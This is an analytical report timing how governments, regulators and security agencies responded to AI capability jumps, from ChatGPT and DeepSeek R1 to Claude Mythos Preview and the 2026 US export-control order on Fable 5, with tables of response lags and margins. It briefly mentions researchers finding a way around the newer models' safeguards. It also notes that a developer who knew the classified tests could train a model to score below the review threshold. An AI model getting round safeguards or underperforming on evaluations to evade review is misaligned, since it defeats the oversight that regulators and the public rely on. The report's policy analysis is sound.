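Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, 56 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order does not name the model, but *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Mythos had partly inspired an earlier draft order, which Trump had recently abandoned. Mythos very likely prompted the final version too. The administration must therefore have recognised the problem well before 2 June, and it spent some of the 56 days on a draft it did not use.

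According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The steps are as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold for "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
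3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The framework's text puts the 30-day review before even selected defenders receive the model, though press reports mostly described it as a review before public release. If the framework had existed in the spring of 2026, the government could have had Mythos Preview for up to 30 days before Apple, Google or Microsoft did. Anthropic had about 50 days between the assumed end of training and the announcement, so a full review might have caused no delay, but only if it had run alongside the company's own tests. Otherwise, defenders would have started their repairs later.

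The order explicitly rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. In this respect it is weaker than Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the threshold were too narrow or 30 days were too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money and leaves "covered frontier model" undefined until the agencies set the threshold. Bills that would require testing before release were still before Congress in July.

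Some parts of the order did not depend on developers. It told agencies to strengthen federal computer systems and prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking done with AI, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). These instructions made existing work more urgent without creating new duties for AI companies.

The agencies appear to have met their deadline of 1 August. On 3 August, 118 days after the Mythos announcement, an official confirmed that the framework was final, and the White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

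On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the AI review framework. By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for its publication. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies, because they had seen the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. Leaving those developers out also matters for safety, because review before release is most valuable for open-source models, which nobody can withdraw afterwards.

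It makes sense to keep the NSA's tests secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score below the threshold. That reasoning applies less clearly to the procedure, the list of participants or the number of models reviewed. Without those facts, outsiders in September could tell when the framework was introduced but not whether it had changed any release decisions.

### An export-control order within three days

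Ten days after ruling out compulsory licences, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which the company had launched on 9 June 2026. Anthropic received an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by disabling the models for every customer, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that night. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around the models' safeguards.

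This came three days after launch and was by far the US government's fastest binding action in any of these cases. Like the Garante, the officials used existing powers against a service that its developer could switch off. The response time was probably even shorter, since it should be measured from the day officials learned of the bypass, but that date is not public.

Anthropic had such short notice that it could not exclude foreign nationals alone, so American customers also lost access to models that the directive did not forbid them to use. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

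The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The suspension had lasted 19 days. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how such orders affect companies' willingness to cooperate with the voluntary review. A developer might reasonably hesitate to show the government an unreleased model's weaknesses if officials could use that information to shut the model down.

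## How quickly did security agencies and financial authorities act?

Security agencies took about three and a half months to publish their first assessments of ChatGPT. In 2026, US financial authorities warned bank chiefs about Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Most actions in these cases were advice, and the few binding orders mainly restricted who could use a particular product.

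We can grade each action by how much it requires. A statement describes a risk, sometimes with general advice, and shows only that an institution has recognised a capability. Guidance, the middle grade, recommends specific measures to a defined audience, which is free to ignore them. An enforceable restriction obliges someone to comply and ends the response lag.

### The first assessments of ChatGPT

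Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a blog post about ChatGPT on 14 March 2023, 104 days after the launch. In *ChatGPT and large language models*, two of its technical directors, David C and Paul J, expected more convincing phishing emails but saw only a low risk that unskilled attackers would write highly capable malware. The model's answers often looked right when they were wrong, so it mainly helped experts, who could check them. The directors expected this to change as models improved. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day, so their assessment covered the previous model.

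Europol, the EU's police agency, followed on 27 March, 117 days after the launch. For its report *ChatGPT* (2023), Europol's specialists held workshops on how criminals could use GPT-3.5, from fraud to writing simple malicious code. They repeated the exercise with GPT-4 and found that every criminal use still worked and that some answers were more advanced. This second check took at most 13 days, which suggests that an agency can reassess a new model quickly once it has a set of cases to try.

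Europol said it held the workshops because of ChatGPT's growing public profile. Developers had been able to use similar models for over a year, so Europol was responding to adoption at least as much as to capability. Private researchers moved faster. Europol cites a December 2022 demonstration in which the security company Check Point used ChatGPT to prepare a complete attack, from the phishing email to remote control of the victim's computer.

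The public dates may also make the police look slower than they were. Europol wrote a longer version of its report for law enforcement only, and officers may have seen some of the findings earlier. Europol sent the report to EU government delegations on 4 May, more than five months after the launch.

On 27 November 2023, 362 days after ChatGPT's launch, the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. CISA (2023) dates its own notice a day earlier. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of all kinds of AI, not only the most advanced models.

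The guidelines help developers protect AI systems from attackers, which is a different problem from the one in the March assessments. Europol had looked at criminals using AI against other people. The guidelines are a response to the spread of AI products in general, and only loosely to what ChatGPT could do.

### Device bans after DeepSeek R1

Governments restricted DeepSeek on official devices within weeks of R1's release on 20 January 2025. On 24 January, an email told some US Navy staff not to use it "in any capacity". Fewer than 40 people originally received the email, according to TechSpot. A spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the email, which early press reports called a ban, was a reminder of existing rules on publicly accessible AI from a September 2023 memo. Those rules were about 16 months older than R1, so the four-day gap between the release and the email shows only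 how soon someone noticed that they applied.

Australia's response is better documented. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, the department's secretary can order government bodies to manage a security risk, and they must comply. On 4 February the secretary ordered them to block DeepSeek's products and remove any existing copies.

The other dates in the table come from *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (OECD, 2025), *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek* (Lim, 2025), StateTech (2025), *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (Insurance Journal, 2026) and, for the US defence act, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Crowell & Moring, 2025).

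| Restriction on official use | Date in 2025 | Days after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | About 1 February | 12 |
| Australia | 4 February | 15 |
| South Korea | 6 February | 17 |
| New York State | 10 February | 21 |
| Virginia | 11 February | 22 |
| Iowa | 19 February | 30 |
| Czech Republic | July | 162–192 |
| Netherlands | Late July | About 190 |
| US Defense Department, by statute | 18 December | 332 |

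R1's release may be the wrong starting date for these bans, which concerned the DeepSeek app and the company's handling of data. The app came out on 10 January, ten days before R1, according to Stars and Stripes. Counting from the app's release raises Australia's lag from 15 days to 25.

The governments that acted fastest already had the legal power to do so, and some had a precedent. Australia had used its power against TikTok in April 2023, and used it again against the Russian security company Kaspersky 17 days after the DeepSeek order. India's finance ministry told staff to avoid ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek, which suggests that it was concerned about confidential data rather than R1's reasoning ability.

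The Dutch privacy regulator warned people about DeepSeek within two weeks, at the end of January. The government did not ban civil servants from using the app until late July, about six months later.

The US defence act took longest. It gave the secretary of defense 30 days to remove DeepSeek from the department's systems and allowed waivers in some cases, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. The deadline fell on 17 January 2026, almost a year after R1's release. The Navy already restricted such tools, so part of the department was protected during the delay.

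### Guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The US agencies were CISA and the NSA (CISA, 2026). It was the alliance's first joint security guidance specifically about AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026).

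The lag depends heavily on the starting date. The guidance came 30 to 31 months after the October 2023 release of SWE-bench, which tests AI on real software faults. It came about 25 months after the coding agent Devin was demonstrated in March 2024, about 11 months after Claude Code's general release in May 2025, and five to six months after November 2025, when programmers noticed that agents had become more reliable.

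Claude Code's release is the fairest starting date for timing this document. The models first tested on SWE-bench rarely succeeded, so organisations had little reason to give such systems access to their networks. By mid-2025, organisations could buy a working product and needed advice on using it.

The guidance tells organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks, give them only the access they need and require human approval where mistakes could cause serious harm. Until security standards mature, it recommends prioritising the ability to contain and reverse errors over efficiency. For lists of possible attacks, it refers readers to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and to OWASP's list for agents, which volunteers had produced and which was published 143 days earlier.

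The six agencies' advice came out 24 days after the Mythos announcement, but was probably not a response to it. The agencies would have had little time to write and agree a text. The advice also mainly helps organisations control their own AI agents, for example with access rules, which an outside attacker using Mythos would not follow.

The guidance is voluntary, though some of it may become binding later. Crowell & Moring expects it to influence the security requirements the US government sets when buying AI. A week later, China's internet regulator and two other agencies published their own policy on agents, which combines safety principles with measures to promote adoption.

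### The warnings before Mythos

Anthropic briefed senior US officials and industry figures about Mythos Preview before announcing it on 7 April 2026, according to a Reuters source cited in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The date of the first briefing is not public.

The earliest dated evidence is a 29 March Axios story about private warnings to the government that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Claw Times, a minor news site, relayed the story and reported that a data leak had revealed the model's existence on 26 March. Both dates are second-hand, so they are less certain than the announcement date.

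On a call about a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of leading technology and security companies about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Varghese (2026) reported this in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*, citing CNBC. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes an April call and reports that a White House briefing on Mythos had made Vance more concerned. If both accounts describe the same call, it took place around the turn of the month.

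### The bank meeting on the day of the announcement

On 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were strengthening their defences, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The head of JPMorgan could not attend, but his bank already had access to Mythos as a member of Project Glasswing.

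The lag is zero days if counted from the announcement, but both the start and end points of that interval are wrong. Officials knew about the model before 7 April, and had known for at least nine days if the Axios story is correct. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes the meeting as "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's earlier talks with the government. The firm is inferring this from the timing, but the inference is reasonable. The zero-day lag therefore depends largely on how early Anthropic chose to warn officials. With a less open developer, they could have had to start on the day of the announcement.

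The end of the interval is just as doubtful. The meeting is evidence that officials recognized the jump in capability, but it does not end the response lag. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. The public learned of it from the press two days later, and White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed it on television the day after that.

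The officials may have chosen the day partly for convenience, because many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry meeting. But they arranged their own meeting at short notice, which suggests that they considered the problem urgent.

The Yale Journal on Regulation commentary, which also proposes a formal procedure for such meetings, argues that although a private warning is not a rule, a court might treat it as a red flag that bank directors had a duty to act on. No court has decided this. Without a record, neither a bank nor anyone suing it could easily prove what officials had said.

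Hassett also told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". If that is true, the government had a part in the most important restriction on Mythos. But Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision, and no published agreement supports Hassett's account, so his claim is weak evidence of a government response.

### After the announcement

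Other authorities began with meetings too, and published advice came later.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Canada's central bank and finance ministry meet banks | 3 |
| By 12 April | British financial authorities begin talks with the NCSC | 5 at most |
| 22 April | A Bank of England group discusses Mythos | 15 |
| 28 April | California issues a security bulletin | 21 |
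| 15 May | British financial authorities issue a joint statement | 38 |
| About 8–12 June | CISA gets full access to the model | 62–66 |

Reuters (2026) relayed the first report of the British talks. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the Bank had already planned to raise Mythos at its next resilience meetings, so it used an existing forum. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group declared the industry "prepared" after the meeting of 22 April. This is weak evidence of readiness because the institutions were assessing themselves.

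Three weeks later the authorities were more cautious in public. A joint statement from the FCA (Britain's financial conduct regulator), the Bank of England and the Treasury warned that current models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the statement added no new requirements but showed how the FCA expected firms to apply existing ones. *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that at the end of May supervisors were still not looking to regulate AI in finance, partly because the technology was moving so fast.

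CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's governor also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on the weaknesses Mythos had found, and that Anthropic agreed. Countries that, unlike the United States, had not been warned before the launch could learn more this way, but this again depended on Anthropic's willingness to share the information.

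The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos itself, so Britain did not have to rely only on Anthropic for evidence. The institute already ran such tests, so it could begin once it had access.

Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, relies on Anthropic's claims, press reports and security companies rather than on such tests. It dates the model's limited release to 14 April, a week after the actual date. A researcher who copied that date would calculate a lag of 14 days instead of 21.

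The bulletin's advice doesn't depend much on how capable Mythos is. It advises public bodies to turn on multi-factor authentication and secure privileged accounts immediately, then to repair critical flaws faster and divide up their networks within 30 to 90 days. Most of this was already standard advice, but the shorter timeline was new.

Anthropic had briefed CISA, the main US agency for defending civilian networks, on its Mythos model by mid-April, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access to the model on 21 April, although the NSA was using it and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, was reportedly testing it.

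CISA got full access only in about the second week of June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the White House had not given it clear instructions for using the model. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and the government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Either could have slowed CISA down, though Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at the agency had done so. The NSA got access despite the same dispute, so the dispute alone does not explain CISA's delay.

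The two months matter because companies and government bodies often rely on CISA to tell them which weaknesses to fix first. An agency can issue a general warning based on a description of a model, but it needs access to the model to find the flaws in its own systems.

### Who had to comply?

| Action | Lag | Grade | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC post on ChatGPT | 104 days | Statement | Nobody |
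| Europol report on ChatGPT | 117 days | Statement | Nobody |
| Guidelines for secure AI development | 362 days | Guidance | Nobody |
| Australia's DeepSeek order | 15 days | Enforceable restriction | Government bodies |
| Five Eyes guidance on agents | About 11 months from Claude Code | Guidance | Nobody |
| US bank meeting on Mythos | 0 days from the announcement | None, as nothing was published | Nobody |
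| California's Mythos bulletin | 21 days | Guidance | Nobody |
| British joint statement | 38 days | Guidance | Nobody, beyond existing rules |
| US export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days from Fable 5's launch | Enforceable restriction | Anthropic |

The grade measures an action's legal force, not how much it reduces the danger. Australia's DeepSeek order was binding but, like the Texas ban, did nothing to stop criminals from using R1's downloadable weights. The bulletin from California had no legal force, but following it would have made a city harder to attack with any model.

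Binding orders can require repairs as well as ban products. In February 2026, Australia used the same power it had used in the DeepSeek case to make government bodies list their Cisco networking systems, install updates and check for break-ins. An order like this would suit Mythos better than a product ban, because the danger comes from flaws in other software.

The American export-control order is the strongest action in the table, but it didn't apply to Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept all its models except Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available. The order came 66 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. It followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the newer models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). As with the bank meeting, officials could act quickly because a company had told them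 about the problem.

The Commerce Department acted so fast by stretching its existing powers. In its letter, it treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that authority, which suggests that at least some legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada went to court to have the order set aside.

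The department had begun to loosen the restriction by then. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and selected partners using Mythos 5. It withdrew the rest of the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, before any court had settled whether the order was lawful.

A government request with no legal force had a similar effect on another AI developer. On the day of the partial exemption, the company announced that, because of the request, it would first release its new models only to a small group of partners. The response lag ends when a release decision changes, even if the change wasn't legally required.

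## Did the responses arrive before wide use?

Before 2026, institutions outside the labs almost always acted on these capability jumps after wide use began. With Claude Mythos Preview, US officials warned the banks 63 days before the general launch of a model of the same class. They finished their procedure for reviewing such models about 55 days after that launch.

These figures are response margins, the number of days from an institution's action to wide deployment. A margin can also be calculated from the institution's first acknowledgement, and the difference between the two margins is the time the institution took to act after that acknowledgement.

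### Margins by institution

In the table, wide use of GPT-3 began with ChatGPT's launch, wide use of ChatGPT began when it reached 100 million users, and wide use of the open-weight models began with the public release of their weights. Wide use of agentic coding began when Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, and wide use of Mythos Preview began with the launch of Claude Fable 5. "Open" means no such action is known. For standards bodies, a published document counts as the action, although nobody has to follow it.

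| Case and date of wide use | Institution | First acknowledgement | First substantive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | +902 | +902 (access on request) |
| | EU | About +12 months | −976 |
| Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | US Congress | −29 | −1,001 (Take It Down Act) |
| ChatGPT, about 29 January 2023 | Anthropic | −233 (safety policy) | −844 (safeguards for Claude Opus 4) |
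| | NIST | About −5 months | −544 |
| | Italy's Garante | −50 to −60 | −60 |
| | China | −72 | −198 |
| | US government | −72 | −274 |
| | EU | −102 | −916 |
| LLaMA, about 3 March 2023 | US Congress | −95 | Open |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Australia | −15 | −15 (app only) |
| Agentic coding, November 2025 | OWASP | About +12 months | −9 to −38 |
| | NIST | About −2 months | Open |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | +63 | +63 |
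| | US government | +63 | +7 (order), −55 (review framework) |
| | British financial authorities | At least +58 | Open |

Labs acted furthest ahead of wide use because they decide when wide use begins. OpenAI's 902-day lead for GPT-3 mostly reflects how long it kept the model behind a waitlist.

With open-weight releases, by contrast, wide use begins on release day, so a government that waits for the release will always be late. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from official devices only 15 days after R1's release, but wide use had already begun. To be early, a government would have had to act in the 130 days between OpenAI's o1 preview and R1, before it knew who would publish a comparable open-weight model or when.

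NIST published its Generative AI Profile on schedule but after generative AI was already in wide use, 544 days after ChatGPT reached 100 million users. The profile was among the results when the White House announced that agencies had met all their deadlines of 26 July 2024 (Axios, 2024).

A rule that comes too late for one jump in AI capability can be in force before the next. When Fable 5 launched, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for 311 days, and California's SB 53 had been in force for 159. eTrade for all calls SB 53 the first enforceable US system aimed at the most powerful models. But having a rule in force early helps little if it doesn't cover the problem or nobody can enforce it. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models didn't begin until 54 days after the launch. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before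 release, and the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to Parekh.

### The Mythos case in full

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and launched Fable 5 on 9 June, a public lead time of 63 days. The bank meeting took place on the day of the announcement, 63 days before the launch. The executive order came 56 days after the announcement, 7 days before the launch. The review framework took 118 days, so it arrived 55 days after the launch.

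Other dates for wide use are also defensible, and the table gives the margin for each.

| Action | Days after announcement | GPT-5.5, 23 April | Fable 5, 9 June | GLM-5.3 weights, about 31 August | Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank meeting | 0 | 16 | 63 | 146 | 211 |
| US testing agreements | 28 | −12 | 35 | 118 | 183 |
| British joint statement | 38 | −22 | 25 | 108 | 173 |
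| European Commission's access agreement | 55 | −39 | 8 | 91 | 156 |
| US executive order | 56 | −40 | 7 | 90 | 155 |
| US export-control order | 66 | −50 | −3 | 80 | 145 |
| US review framework | 118 | −102 | −55 | 28 | 93 |
| US testing bill | Open after 173 | Below −157 | Below −110 | Below −27 | Below 38 |

On 5 May, NIST announced agreements with AI developers that let CAISI examine their models, sometimes with safeguards removed. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that Anthropic would give it access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. On the day of the Mythos announcement, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill to require safety testing. The bill was still stalled in late September, Parekh reports, and a House committee chairman expected no vote on AI legislation until the next year.

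The case for using 9 June is that, from that day, only safeguards kept the public from the underlying model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 shares this model with the restricted Mythos 5. Three days later, the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That must mean people who could use it, since three days is too short to gain that many active users.

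The main argument against that date is that safeguards kept the hacking ability out of wide use. GPT-5.5 makes an earlier date possible. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten runs each are far too few to show which model is better. But OpenAI could still block GPT-5.5's users, and the best date for hacking is probably when nobody could block users any longer. That was some time between August and 4 November. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to perform at Mythos 5's level on its new tests.

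By that standard the review framework arrived 28 to 93 days early, but this did little good because the framework doesn't cover the kind of wide use it preceded. It leaves out open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

The framework's date is uncertain by a few days. The margin of −55 days counts from the White House's confirmation on 3 August. If the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, as an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the margin is −53 or slightly higher. On 4 August, companies reviewed what Forlini (2026) called the current draft in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and it was unclear whether the text was final. If it wasn't, the margin is −56 or lower.

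Even if President Trump had signed the order two weeks earlier, the framework would still have been due after Fable 5's launch. The order gave agencies 60 days to write the framework, so he would have had to sign by 10 April, three days after the announcement, for the deadline to fall before the launch. He postponed signing by two weeks over concerns about innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Without the postponement, the order's margin would have been about 21 days and the framework's about −41.

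The export-control order came three days after wide use began (a margin of −3), but it led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July. If wide use is counted from that date instead, the margin of every earlier action grows by 22 days, and the executive order's becomes 29. Governments can partly undo the effect of a slightly late response when the model is closed, but not for GLM-5.3 or Kimi, which are open models.

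Changing the starting date has no such effect. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that a data leak had revealed Mythos. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, according to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Starting date | Lead time to Fable 5 | Lag to the executive order | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, internal use | 105 | 98 | 7 |
| 26 March, leak | 75 | 68 | 7 |
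| 7 April, announcement | 63 | 56 | 7 |

### GPT-3 or ChatGPT?

In older cases, whether a response came before or after wide use can seem to depend on the start date chosen. One example is China's deep synthesis rules, which cover generated text and came into force on 10 January 2023.

| | Starting with GPT-3 | Starting with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | 28 May 2020 | 30 November 2022 |
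| Wide use | 30 November 2022, ChatGPT's launch | About 29 January 2023, 100 million users |
| Lead time | 916 | 60 |
| Total lag | 957 | 41 |
| Response margin | −41 | +19 |

The rules arrived 41 days after wide use for GPT-3 and 19 days before it for ChatGPT. The results differ because the two cases use different dates for wide use. If both used 29 January 2023, the GPT-3 lead time would be 976 days and the rules would be 19 days early in both cases. A researcher who changes the start date should therefore say whether the end date has changed too.

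It is worse to measure the lag and the lead time from different starting points. Italy's Garante acted 120 days after ChatGPT's launch. If we subtract that lag from the 916 days between GPT-3 and wide use, the Garante appears to have acted 796 days before wide use. It actually acted 60 days after wide use if we measure both from ChatGPT, or 120 days after if we measure both from GPT-3. This mistake is easy to make when one source gives the lag and another gives the spread of the technology.

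The threshold for wide use matters even more. ChatGPT's weekly users reached 10% of the American population about 700 days after launch. The Garante acted about 580 days before that date, China's generative AI measures came about 440 days before it, and President Biden's executive order about 370. The EU's duties for general-purpose models still came about 280 days after it. Both thresholds are defensible. Privacy breaches could affect people as soon as they typed something into the chatbot, so the Garante needed to act early, but a labour ministry could reasonably have used the later date.

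### Are institutions getting faster?

First reactions to sudden, well-publicised releases have become much quicker, but the speed of the measures that follow shows no clear trend. The table counts time from each public release or announcement, and its last two columns give the first binding or operational measure.

| Case | First reaction by officials or legislators | Days | First measure | Days |
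|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Letter to the White House | 29 | Take It Down Act | 1,001 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | NCSC blog post | 104 | Italy's order | 120 |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Senators' letter to Meta | 95 | None on open weights | Open |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | US Navy email | 4 | Italy's restriction on the app | 10 |
| Claude Code, May 2025 | NIST's request for information | About 8 months | None | Open |
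| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US bank meeting | 0 | US review framework | 118 |

If Claude Code is excluded, institutions reacted fastest to the two most recent of the five remaining cases. That would happen one time in ten if the order were random, so it is weak evidence of a trend toward faster reactions. Claude Code breaks the pattern, because officials took longer to react to it than to ChatGPT. It was a gradual change with no single alarming day.

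The zero for Mythos also depends on Anthropic, which briefed the American and British governments when it announced the model, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. OpenAI hadn't expected ChatGPT to matter much, so it had little reason to give such a warning. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a change in what developers tell governments.

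Comparing similar measures from the same government is more informative. The first US executive order after ChatGPT came 334 days later, and the one after Mythos came 56 days later. The deadlines they set were also shorter, with 270 days for NIST's profile in the first order and 60 for the review framework in the second. But the 2026 order made review voluntary, and an administration can write a weaker order sooner, so the shorter times don't show that the government has become faster at producing comparable orders.

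The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act took about a fifth as long as the Act itself. *Becoming Ungovernable* notes that national governments agreed their position on the amendments in weeks, a pace the original Act never approached. Much of this faster work went into postponing duties under the Act, although governments also added the ban on AI-made intimate images.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from informal practice. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI announced the restriction on 26 June and released the model on 9 July, according to Forlini, so the request changed a release decision at least 13 days before wide release. Google said it had also given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. Official approval before a wide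 release "would have been unthinkable just months ago", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). These reviews began before the framework existed, so the framework's margin of −55 understates how early the government was involved. The reviews also depended on the companies' cooperation, which came shortly after officials had shown that they could take a product off the market.

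Six cases can't establish a rate of improvement. They differ in how dangerous the capability was, who announced it and what powers officials already had. The open cases would also raise any average response time if they ended. No new binding duty for developers is known to have followed Mythos, but China took 258 days after ChatGPT and the EU took 976, so it is too early to call the response to Mythos slower.

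### Adoption against rules

Comparing growth rates is another way to judge whether institutions are keeping up. According to estimates in the analysis that timed governments' responses to six AI milestones, business adoption had grown 8.4-fold since 2023 and binding rules 2.4-fold, a ratio of 3.5.

The adoption figure is the share of US businesses paying for AI, which rose from 5.2% in January 2023 to 43.8% in September 2025, according to Ramp data reported by the World Economic Forum (2025). The figure for rules appears to be the number of AI-related regulations that US federal agencies issued, which rose from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024.

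If so, the periods don't match. Adoption had 32 months to grow and the rules had one year. Growing 8.4-fold in 32 months is the same as growing about 2.2-fold a year:

8.4^(12/32) ≈ 2.2

The yearly count of new rules grew 2.4-fold in the one year measured, slightly faster than adoption over a comparable period. This doesn't show that governments were keeping up, because one year is a short sample and both numbers started low, which makes large multiples easy to reach. The two measures are also hard to compare, since one is a share of businesses and the other is a count of new documents, and a business that starts paying for AI doesn't require any fixed number of new regulations.

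The count also depends on the level of government. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that US federal policy had shifted towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. A federal count would miss the states' activity, and a total would count a law on chatbot labels the same as a law on dangerous models. The ratio of 3.5 compares how fast two totals grew. It doesn't show whether any rule arrived before the capability it was meant to govern, so it shouldn't be used as a response margin.

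### Reports that governments are falling behind

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that governments were increasingly falling behind AI. According to Parekh's summary, the newspaper drew on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, and concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. It found that laws passed two years earlier were having limited effect and bills were stalling without a vote. A British member of parliament told the newspaper that governments think in years rather than weeks or months.

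Interviews like these are good evidence of what people inside the process believe and where it stalls, but they don't show how long institutions took to respond, because they have no common starting date and no definition of a response. The summary also gives no comparable figures for earlier technologies, which the claim of "one of the widest gaps ever" would need. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) describes a UN panel that reached a similar judgement in July.

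The same newspaper had reached much the same verdict nearly three years earlier in *How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.’s Harms* (2023, archived by News Sniffer), which blamed rapid and unpredictable progress, governments' lack of AI knowledge and their bureaucracy. The later verdict was, if anything, harsher, even though between the two articles the EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect and the time officials took to first react to prominent releases had fallen from months to days.

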